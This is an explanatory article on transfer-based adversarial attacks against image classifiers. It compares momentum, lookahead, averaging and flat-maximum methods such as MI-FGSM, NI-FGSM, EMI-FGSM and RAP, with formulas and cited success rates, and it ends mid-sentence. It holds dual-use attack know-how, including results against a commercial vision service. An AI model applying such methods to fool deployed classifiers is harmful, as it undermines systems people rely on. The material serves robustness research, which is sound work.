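# Lookahead and virtual-step gradients in transfer-based adversarial attacks

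## What does it mean for an attack to overfit its surrogate?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph that the model labels correctly until an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person barely notices. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and found that a large share of them still fooled the classifier.

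*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives the definition that most studies use. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ that $f$ labels correctly, the altered image $x' = x + \delta$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation limit. In work on transfer, $\epsilon$ is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers set $\epsilon$ to 16. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at or below 16 because people see a change of that size as faint noise, if they see it at all. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once.

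Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why that freedom matters so much. Suppose a model is just a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and its weights have average magnitude $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

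The attacker uses the loss, written $J(x, y)$ for an image $x$ with true class $y$, to measure how wrong the model is and work out which way to push each pixel. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. An attack raises the loss by adjusting the image while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas training lowers it by adjusting the weights. The input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increases. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. This pair of passes is one gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

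All of this assumes that the attacker can see inside the model (a white-box attack). An attacker who cannot (a black-box attack) can still craft the example on another model for the same task, called the surrogate, and submit it to the unseen model, called the target. If the target misclassifies the example too, the example has transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues already described the same altered input fooling models with different architectures and different training data.

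The transfer success rate is the share of examples crafted on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, instead define a "fooling rate" that excludes examples that failed on the surrogate. The two figures diverge when an attack often fails on the surrogate. Both are averages over images and predict poorly whether a single example will transfer, so a high average offers little assurance to an attacker who can't risk one failure. Katzir and Elovici trained 100 digit classifiers that differed from their surrogate only in their random starting weights, then tested 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images on all of them. The chance of transfer varied little among examples made from the same image (an average standard deviation of 0.02) but much more over the whole set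 (0.18).

Researchers use transfer attacks to measure robustness because the attacks need no access to the target and mimic what an outsider could do. But a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) concluded that iterative attacks transfer poorly and that this gives networks some indirect protection against black-box attackers. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues crafted examples on six models at once and tested them on a seventh, which had been trained on adversarial examples from other models. The plain iterative attack fooled the seventh model 18.7% of the time, while a modified version using the same six surrogates fooled it 40.3% of the time, so much of the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the attack.

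### Three updates

The oldest of the gradient attacks in this line is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true class and $x^{adv}$ the adversarial example. The sign function reduces each non-zero entry of the gradient to $+1$ or $-1$, so the attack moves the corresponding pixel value up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. This takes one gradient evaluation.

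A single step trusts the gradient at the clean image over the whole distance. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, which gives the iterative method (I-FGSM):

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\big) \Big\}$$

The index $t$ counts the $T$ iterations from 0 to $T-1$, and $\alpha$ is the attack step size, the distance each pixel moves in one iteration. $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, and their rule for the number of iterations gives 20 when $\epsilon$ is 16. Later papers mostly set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so with ten iterations and $\epsilon = 16$, each iteration moves a pixel by 1.6 levels. The steps then cannot add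 up to more than $\epsilon$, so clipping to the perturbation limit has no effect.

Dong and colleagues added a memory. Their momentum method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

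The total starts at $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ (mu) sets how much of the old total carries over. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ it weighs every past gradient equally. The denominator is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it puts the gradients on one scale, since their magnitudes vary a lot between iterations. If the gradient at some pixel is clearly positive for five iterations and then turns slightly negative, I-FGSM immediately reverses the direction in which it changes that pixel, whereas MI-FGSM keeps the original direction because the total is still positive.

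### A better fit and a worse result

Iterating an attack can make it better at fooling the surrogate but worse at fooling other models. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin et al., 2019) reports results for two successive versions of Google's Inception image classifier, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target. Examples crafted with FGSM fool the surrogate 67.1% of the time and the target 26.7% of the time. I-FGSM, which uses more gradient evaluations, raises the first figure to 99.9% but lowers the second to 20.7%.

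An attack overfits its surrogate when it raises the surrogate's loss in ways that do not raise the target's. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* measured transfer between two Inception-v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Of the examples that fooled one network, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the other, compared with 46% for the iterative method and 13% for a variant that steered towards the class the surrogate rated least likely. Because the networks shared an architecture, whatever failed to transfer must have depended on the particular weights from one training run. The paper offers overfitting to network parameters as a possible explanation but does not test it. Its rates also cover only examples that had already fooled the source, which may make FGSM look better, because the images on which a crude attack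 succeeds are probably the easy ones.

FGSM's advantage does not depend on that way of counting. Dong and colleagues counted every example, testing four surrogates against six targets each, and FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairings. Both exceptions had Inception-v3 as the target. MI-FGSM transferred better than both methods in every pairing. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, its success rate was 48.8%, against 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM, and it still fooled the surrogate every time.

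### The attack as a learner

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Dong and colleagues suggested that crafting an adversarial example resembles training a model. In Lin and colleagues' version of the analogy, the image corresponds to the trained parameters because it is what the attack adjusts, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the targets correspond to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, so methods that improve generalisation, such as a better optimiser or more training data, might also improve attacks.

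The analogy with training a model is imperfect, most obviously because a plain attack has a training set of one model. An input to Inception-v3 has 299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels, so the attacker is fitting 268,203 adjustable values to a single training item, and overfitting is to be expected. The targets are also a poor test set. Test data should be a fresh sample from the population that supplied the training data, but the targets in these papers are a handful of well-known classifiers, several of them from the Inception family. Researchers also tune on the targets. Dong and colleagues, for example, found the best value of $\mu$, about 1.0, by measuring success rates against three networks that are also targets in their main results.

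Still, if the trouble comes from having one training model, as the analogy suggests, then iteration should help transfer rather than hurt it when examples are crafted on several models. It did when Dong and colleagues crafted examples on three networks together. FGSM fooled the held-out Inception-v3 45.7% of the time and I-FGSM 72.1%. I-FGSM did better on each of the four networks they held out in turn, with the narrowest gap at ResNet-152 (35.9% for FGSM against 43.5% for I-FGSM).

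### Do more iterations always hurt?

A learner that overfits should do worse on new data the longer it trains, and plain iterative attacks often transfer worse the more iterations they run. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Dong and colleagues raised the number of iterations $T$ from 1 to 10 and found that I-FGSM's success against the other networks gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's held up. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) tested up to 20 iterations and reports that several iterative attacks became less successful against Inception-v4. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test with ResNet-18 as surrogate and more recent targets, including two vision transformers. Two iterations were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time, but one iteration transferred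 better than four or five.

Momentum delays the loss of transferability from overfitting, but extra iterations still don't improve transfer. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) increased MI-FGSM from 10 to 300 iterations on a ResNet-50 surrogate, and success rates against the target models either barely improved or fell slightly. Against Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

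Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradients taken near the clean image point in directions that many models share, and that the directions become more specific to the surrogate as the image moves away. They first tested this idea by taking larger steps early and smaller ones later. This raised transfer by 2.7 to 3 points on average, depending on the schedule, but the attack still transferred worse than plain FGSM.

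In other experiments, running the attack for more iterations improved transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that 50 iterations beat 10 by an average of 6.9% on undefended targets. *SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, reports that the success rate of an attack called MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Both experiments used attacks that randomly resize the image before each gradient evaluation, which Gu and colleagues class as data augmentation, a way to keep the attack from overfitting the surrogate. This fits the learning analogy, since a learner with more varied data can train for longer. Still, for one of the augmented attacks in the 2021 paper, success against defended targets rose with more iterations and then fell, and *SoK* points out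 that an attacker cannot know the best stopping point beforehand.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) is harder to reconcile with the overfitting explanation, because it finds that I-FGSM with enough iterations transfers better than FGSM, even without augmentation. The paper also draws attention to a difference in step size that other comparisons tend to blur with the difference in iteration count. Under the convention $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the step shrinks as the number of iterations grows. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times in ten steps of 1.6 levels ends 6.4 levels from its starting value, while FGSM would have moved it the full 16. So when $T$ rises from 1 to 10, the total perturbation usually gets smaller, and that alone could make it transfer less well.

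Dong and colleagues noticed that momentum makes successive steps agree more, which leaves a larger overall perturbation within the same limit, and they allowed that this might account for some of its advantage. Perturbation size cannot be the full explanation, because FGSM already moves practically every pixel as far as the limit permits. If total size alone determined transfer, no iterative attack could beat FGSM, but I-FGSM does with enough iterations. This suggests that plain attacks on one surrogate do overfit, and that the familiar downward curve reflects both overfitting and a shrinking perturbation, in unknown proportions.

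### Three kinds of simulated step

One family of remedies adds a simulated step to get a better gradient or a better path. The attacker then discards the step, undoes it or cuts it back.

- The image can take the step: the attacker computes the gradient at a lookahead point, a shifted image that the attack has not actually moved to, and applies it to the real one, as Lin and colleagues do in their Nesterov method, NI-FGSM.
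- The surrogate can take the step: a temporary update of its weights, or model step, means that the gradient comes from a model that has partly adapted to the attack.
- The attack step can itself be oversized: the image moves by more than $\epsilon/T$ at each iteration, may overshoot the perturbation limit on the way, and goes back inside it only when the attacker clips it after the last iteration (a virtual step).

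The names are unreliable, even in the papers themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe NI-FGSM as "pre-computation" on one page and as a way to "look ahead" on the next. "Virtual" was used earlier in virtual adversarial training, a method for training models, where it refers to labels that the model supplies for itself, not to the length of a step. It is safer to check in the algorithm what moves and when the attacker moves it back than to rely on the name.

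## How does looking ahead along the attack's own path change the gradient?

An optimiser with momentum moves partly along its newest gradient and partly along gradients it computed earlier. The earlier gradients alone determine the second part, so the optimiser can make that part of the move first and compute the new gradient where it lands. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a method that works this way in 1983, and machine-learning researchers call it Nesterov's accelerated gradient. For a model in training, with weights $\theta$ and loss $J$, the update is:

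$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t - \alpha\mu v_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha v_{t+1}$$

Here $v$ is the running total of gradients, $\mu$ the decay factor and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (\theta_t - \alpha\mu v_t) - \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t - \alpha\mu v_t)$$

Each update therefore moves along the gradient total accumulated over earlier steps, then takes an ordinary gradient step from the point it reaches. Plain momentum makes the same two moves but computes the gradient before the first one, so that gradient may be out of date by the time the first move ends.

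Nesterov proved that on smooth convex functions (those shaped like a single bowl), the error of his method after $k$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$, compared with $1/k$ for plain gradient descent. A deep network's loss is not convex in its input pixels, so the proof does not apply to attacks, and the case for using the method there has to be empirical.

### NI-FGSM line by line

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* carries the idea over to attacks. The signs flip, because an attack raises the loss:

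$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{nes}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{nes}_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{ x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \big\}$$

The first line forms the lookahead point by shifting the image along the momentum $g_t$. In the first iteration $g_0 = 0$, so the lookahead point is the image itself. The second line computes the gradient at the lookahead point and adds it to the momentum, whereas MI-FGSM adds the gradient at the image. The third line takes the update step from the real image $x^{adv}_t$, and the attack discards the lookahead point. Each iteration still needs only one gradient evaluation.

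In Nesterov's method for training, the jump to the lookahead point is the first part of the next move. This is no longer true in NI-FGSM, because the sign function moves every pixel by $\alpha$ regardless of the size of its entry in $g_{t+1}$, while the jump is $\alpha\mu g_t$, whose length depends on how the attacker scales $g$. The lookahead point lies roughly in the direction of travel, but it may be much nearer or further away than the point the attack is about to reach.

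### The curvature term

A Taylor expansion shows what the shifted gradient contains that the ordinary one lacks. For a short jump,

$$\nabla_x J(x + \alpha\mu g) \approx \nabla_x J(x) + \alpha\mu H g$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. For an Inception-v3 input this matrix would have about 72 billion entries. The attack never has to build it, because evaluating one gradient at a shifted point gives the product $Hg$ as part of the result.

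Suppose the loss peaks when a certain pixel has risen by 5 levels. The pixel has risen by 4 so far, and momentum carries the lookahead point to 6. The gradient at the real image is still positive, so MI-FGSM adds to momentum that is already too large. At the lookahead point the gradient is negative, so NI-FGSM starts reducing the momentum an iteration earlier. In the formula, the curvature is negative and the momentum positive, so their product opposes the momentum. Where the curvature is positive, the slope gets steeper ahead and the extra term reinforces the momentum.

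Most entries of $H$ concern pairs of different pixels. For example, how much brightening an edge pixel changes the loss depends on whether its neighbours brighten too. Momentum changes all the pixels at once, and the lookahead gradient gives the slope at each pixel after they have all changed. This corrects for momentum being out of date, since it is built from gradients at earlier versions of the image.

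The attack updates each pixel using only the sign of the accumulated gradient $g_{t+1}$, so the curvature term changes the image only where it is large enough to flip that sign.

### How far does the jump go?

Whether the term is ever that large depends on how the attack normalizes each gradient. The published formulas of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM divide the gradient by its $L_1$ norm, but code can instead divide by the mean absolute value of the entries, which is the $L_1$ norm divided by the number of entries. Switching between the two multiplies $g$ by a constant. MI-FGSM crafts the same image either way because it uses only the sign of $g$, but NI-FGSM's jump also depends on the size of $g$.

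Dividing an Inception-v3 gradient by its $L_1$ norm makes the absolute values of its 268,203 entries sum to 1, so they average about 0.0000037. In a ten-iteration attack, the jump is longest before the last gradient, when $g$ holds nine earlier ones. If all nine point the same way and $\mu = 1$, the absolute values in $g$ average 0.000034, and multiplying by $\alpha = 1.6$ levels gives an average jump of about 0.00005 levels.

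Such a small jump barely changes the gradient. Even if the gradient at a pixel fell from full strength to zero over one level, a shift of 0.00005 levels would change it by only 0.005%. Networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers in the brighter half of the pixel range are about 0.000015 levels apart. The average jump in the second iteration is less than half that gap, so rounding tends to remove it at those pixels.

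Dividing by the mean absolute value gives each gradient's entries an average size of 1. Nine aligned gradients then give an average jump of 14.4 levels, 268,203 times as long as the tiny jump. That is an upper bound, because successive gradients partly cancel. If they were unrelated, their sum would grow roughly with the square root of their number, and the jump would be about 5 levels. At the upper bound, the lookahead point can lie 28.8 levels from the clean image, because the nine real steps have already covered 14.4. This is far outside the limit of 16, but the formula does not clip the lookahead point. The Taylor expansion is accurate for the tiny jump, where the curvature term is negligible, but only suggestive for the long one, where the gradient may change direction several times.

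Torchattacks, a widely used library of attacks for PyTorch, divides by the mean absolute value. Its default settings are a limit of 8 levels, a step of 2 and ten iterations, so the jump can reach 18 levels on average, more than twice the perturbation limit. The library's version of SI-NI-FGSM, which combines NI-FGSM with scaled copies of the image, is modified from the code that Lin and colleagues released, so their experiments probably used the long jump too. Their results also suggest this, because a jump of 0.00005 levels could hardly have produced the improvements they found. However, implementing NI-FGSM from the printed formula gives an attack very close to MI-FGSM.

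The printed settings are also inconsistent. The text gives $T = 16$ iterations and $\alpha = 1.6$, but the algorithm sets $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, which is 1 for $\epsilon = 16$ and $T = 16$. The text describes these settings as those of Dong and colleagues, who used ten iterations. With $T = 10$, the formula gives the stated 1.6, so $T = 16$ is probably a misprint. If it is not, the upper bound on the long jump becomes 15 levels with a step of 1, or 24 with a step of 1.6.

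### Does NI-FGSM transfer better than MI-FGSM?

Lin and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with 4 to 16 iterations and tested them on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM with the same number of iterations and needed fewer iterations to reach a given success rate. In their comparison with older attacks, NI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 52.6% of the time. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks on the same 1,000 images and measured success rates of 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM.

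A gain of 7.4 points is sizeable, but results for MI-FGSM on this pair of models vary between papers. Dong and colleagues reported 48.8%, which differs from the MI-FGSM result used to calculate the gain by more than half of the gain itself. The advantage also disappeared on targets trained on adversarial examples. NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM tied at 13.4% on one adversarially trained Inception-v3, and NI-FGSM was slightly behind on a second one and on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

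Later experiments with ResNet surrogates found much less benefit from looking ahead. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM as baselines for its own method. The experiments used ten iterations, a step of 1.6 levels and $\mu = 1$, and averaged results over ten runs. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as surrogates and nine vision transformers as targets, NI-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM in 16 of 18 pairings, by at most 1.4 points. It did better on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, also by at most 1.4 points.

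*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred attacks under the same settings, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM on ten of the twelve targets and defences, and its average gain over all twelve was 1.9 points. Much of that average comes from VGG-16 and the small network MobileNet-v2, where the gains were 8.6 and 5.9 points.

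| Experiment | Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | 36.3% | 41.0% |
| | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v4 | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 11.7% | 11.3% |
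| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| | ResNet-50 | ViT | 14.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing by the $L_1$ norm could explain the near-ties, because it would have made Chen and colleagues' NI-FGSM almost identical to MI-FGSM, but their results with variance tuning make this less likely. Variance tuning corrects the gradient using the average gradient at random points around the image, and it can be combined with momentum (VMI-FGSM) or with Nesterov's jump (VNI-FGSM). From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, VMI-FGSM succeeded 28.6% of the time and VNI-FGSM 23.0%. VNI-FGSM was worse in all 18 pairings with transformers. A jump of a ten-thousandth of a level could not cause that difference, so unless their NI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM scaled the momentum differently, the jump in NI-FGSM was long enough to affect the attack but did not improve it.

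The surrogate may be responsible instead, since the consistent gains come from Inception models and a jump length that suits one network could overshoot on another. But this doesn't explain the 8.6 points on VGG-16 in the 2026 benchmark, where the surrogate was a ResNet-50.

The two newer experiments use the same surrogate architecture, number and size of images, perturbation limit, step size and iteration count, yet MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 40.4% of the time in one and 57.9% in the other. Different pretrained weights or preprocessing could explain this gap, which is twice as large as the biggest gain from switching from MI-FGSM to NI-FGSM in any of these cases.

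Chance accounts for the smallest differences, since a gap of 0.4 points on 1,000 images is only four images. The standard deviations that Chen and colleagues report are mostly well under one point, but they measure variation between runs on one set of images, not variation between sets. Running NI-FGSM at several jump lengths on one Inception and one ResNet surrogate, with the weights held fixed, would help considerably to separate the explanations.

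### Another direction, and more points along it

In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues accepted that looking ahead helps but doubted that momentum is the right direction to look in. Momentum is designed to be stable, and for that it mixes in gradients from many iterations ago, which may describe the current surroundings poorly. Their first variant, PI-FGSM, looks ahead along the previous iteration's gradient alone:

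$$\tilde{x}^{adv}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \tilde{g}_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde{g}_{t-1}$ is the gradient from the previous lookahead point. The rest of the attack is the same as NI-FGSM. (The 2026 benchmark uses the abbreviation PI-FGSM for an unrelated "patch-wise" attack.) From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the change of direction raised the success rate from 51.9% to 60.2%.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the older gradients make momentum imprecise. But the two attacks also differ in the length of their jumps. NI-FGSM's jump can grow up to ninefold over ten iterations because momentum accumulates, while PI-FGSM's jump uses a single gradient, which does not accumulate. NI-FGSM's jump may therefore have had a reasonable direction but been too long. The printed formula for PI-FGSM does not determine its jump length either, because it uses the raw gradient without normalisation.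 The length depends on how steep the loss is and on whether the code stores pixel values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

Their second variant, EMI-FGSM (enhanced momentum), samples $N$ points on the line through the image in that direction and averages the gradients:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(x^{adv}_t + c_i \cdot \bar{g}_{t-1},\, y\big)$$

The attack normalises $\bar{g}_t$, adds it to the momentum and steps from the real image as before. The coefficients $c_i$ lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. The recommended settings are $N = 11$ and $\eta = 7$ with even spacing, so the coefficients run from $-7$ to $7$ in steps of 1.4. This attack raised the success rate on Inception-v4 to 72.7%. It also did better on adversarially trained targets, where NI-FGSM had gained nothing. On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, it reached 20.3%, compared with 13.4% for both older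 attacks.

Five of the eleven points lie ahead of the image, one lies on it and five lie behind it. So EMI-FGSM looks back as much as it looks ahead, and the Taylor expansion shows what follows:

$$\bar{g}_t \approx \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) + \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\Big) H \bar{g}_{t-1}$$

The coefficients sum to zero, so the curvature term cancels. The most successful member of this group therefore lacks the term that NI-FGSM adds. It differs from the ordinary gradient only by averaging over a stretch of the loss surface, which smooths out bumps that are narrow in that direction. If overfitting the surrogate means following such bumps, averaging directly counters it, and anticipation may contribute little. The single-point PI-FGSM keeps its curvature term and beat NI-FGSM, so anticipation may still help where there is no averaging.

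Wang and colleagues' experiments with EMI-FGSM's settings fit the averaging account. With one sampled point, the method reduces to MI-FGSM. Transfer rises quickly as the number of points grows to 11, and slowly after that. Widening the interval helps up to about $\eta = 3$, makes little difference between 4 and 7, and hurts slightly beyond 7. Coefficients drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, which can also average out to zero, work about as well as evenly spaced ones.

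Direction also affected success rates in their tests. Sampling along the momentum gave considerably lower success rates than sampling along the previous gradient. So did sampling at random around the image, except on adversarially trained targets, where it did slightly better. But those random points lay within one step of the image, 1.6 levels per pixel. Variance tuning samples at random from a much larger neighbourhood, up to 24 levels in the runs of Chen and colleagues. There, VMI-FGSM beat EMI-FGSM on ViT-B/16 by 28.6% to 19.3% but lost on VGG-16 by 56.5% to 63.9%. The two methods also averaged over different numbers of points, 20 for VMI-FGSM and 11 for EMI-FGSM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but it suggests that random directions can compete if the points are far enough from the image.

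Unlike NI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM clearly improves on MI-FGSM in both newer experiments. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 43.1% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v4, against 26.7% for MI-FGSM. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports averages of 54.7% for EMI-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, including the surrogate. Xiaosen Wang is first author of both the benchmark and EMI-FGSM, which makes the agreement of Chen's separate group more valuable. EMI-FGSM needs eleven gradient evaluations per iteration, compared with one for NI-FGSM.

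Other researchers have tried smaller extensions of the lookahead. Jang (2022) suspected that looking ahead only once limits the gain, and proposed a more elaborate lookahead attack, LI-FGSM, in *Strengthening the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Using Advanced Looking Ahead*. IE-FGSM averages only two gradients, one at the image and one at a point ahead of it along the current gradient. It scores 43.1% on average in the 2026 benchmark, 3.1 points above NI-FGSM and 11.6 below EMI-FGSM.

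## Why would an attacker look towards lower loss?

NI-FGSM computes its gradient further along the attack's path, where the surrogate's loss is usually higher. Other attacks compute the gradient at a nearby point where the surrogate's loss is lower, then use it to update the current image. The aim is to finish on a flat maximum, a region of high loss where small changes to the image have little effect on the loss.

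The idea comes from research linking flat minima of the training loss to better generalisation. If transfer resembles generalisation, an adversarial example on a broad hill in the surrogate's loss should transfer better than one on a narrow peak.

Suppose that only one pixel matters, and that the surrogate's loss is close to zero around the pixel's original value. Brightening the pixel by 7 levels raises the loss to 9, the top of a narrow peak that falls to zero within 3 levels on each side. Darkening it by 9 levels raises the loss to only 6, but this is the top of a broad hill that takes 6 levels to fall to zero on each side. The target has the same loss curve, shifted by 3 levels. At the top of the surrogate's narrow peak, the target's loss is therefore 0, and it still classifies the image correctly. At the top of the broad hill, the target's loss is 3, which leaves the true class a probability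 of about 5%.

Each level of shift reduces the loss on the target by 3 units at the narrow peak and by 1 at the broad hill, so the broad hill gives the higher loss only if the two curves are more than 1.5 levels apart. The example also assumes that the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the target has no hill on the dark side, the breadth of the surrogate's hill is irrelevant.

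### RAP and the lowest point nearby

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, wrote the search for a flat maximum as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\; \min_{\lVert n \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} \; J(x^{adv} + n,\, y)$$

The inner problem is to find the shift $n$, within $\epsilon_n$ levels per pixel, that lowers the surrogate's loss the most. This shift is called the reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). The outer problem is to move the image to where even the lowest nearby loss is high. In the example with $\epsilon_n = 3$, the lowest loss is 0 near the top of the narrow peak and 3 near the top of the broad hill, so the broad hill is the better solution.

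At each iteration, the attack starts from $n = 0$ and repeats a downhill step several times:

$$n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv} + n, y)\big)$$

It then moves the real image uphill, using the gradient at the low point, and discards $n$:

$$x^{adv} \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{ x^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv} + n, y)\big) \big\}$$

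Qin and colleagues mostly used $\epsilon_n = 16$ and $\alpha_n = 2$, which gives eight inner steps, and ran the outer loop for 400 iterations.

With these settings, RAP cannot be solving the max-min problem as written. The adversarial example is never more than 16 levels from the clean image, so the inner problem's neighbourhood always includes the clean image. An exact search of that neighbourhood would therefore never find a minimum loss above the clean image's own. RAP works only because eight steps down the local slope usually end somewhere other than the clean image. Its success is evidence for computing gradients at a point some way downhill, which is a weaker claim than the max-min problem suggests.

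RAP's gains are large but uneven. Across the models that Qin and colleagues tested, it raised the average success rate of I-FGSM by 9.6 points and that of MI-FGSM by 16.3. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 50.3% to 75.9%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, RAP did little for I-FGSM, whose success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 53.7% to 53.0%.

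During the first iterations, RAP does slightly worse than the attack it modifies, probably because there is little point in looking for a flat region of high loss while the image's loss is still low. Qin and colleagues therefore also tried a late start, with no inner steps for the first 100 iterations. The late start matters most for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the target model to choose one particular wrong class. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, MI-FGSM succeeded 6.3% of the time, RAP 17.5% and late-start RAP 29.6%. Against Google's Cloud Vision service, adding late-start RAP to a combination of other methods raised the number of successful targeted attacks from 232 to 342 out of 500 images.

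### PGN and the length of the gradient

A flat place is also one where the gradient is short. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, used this to build an attack called PGN (penalizing gradient norm). They wanted to maximise the loss minus $\lambda$ times the longest gradient in the neighbourhood. Finding the longest gradient is impractical, so the attack picks a random neighbour and maximises the penalised loss there:

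$$J(x, y) - \lambda \lVert g(x) \rVert_2, \qquad g(x) = \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

where $x$ now stands for the random neighbour. To climb this function, the attacker needs the gradient of the norm. The norm is the square root of $\sum_i g_i^2$, so its derivative with respect to pixel $j$ is $\sum_i g_i H_{ij} / \lVert g \rVert_2$, where $H$ is the Hessian. For all pixels together, the gradient of the penalised loss is:

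$$g - \lambda \frac{H g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

By the same Taylor expansion as for NI-FGSM, a short step of length $\alpha$ downhill gives

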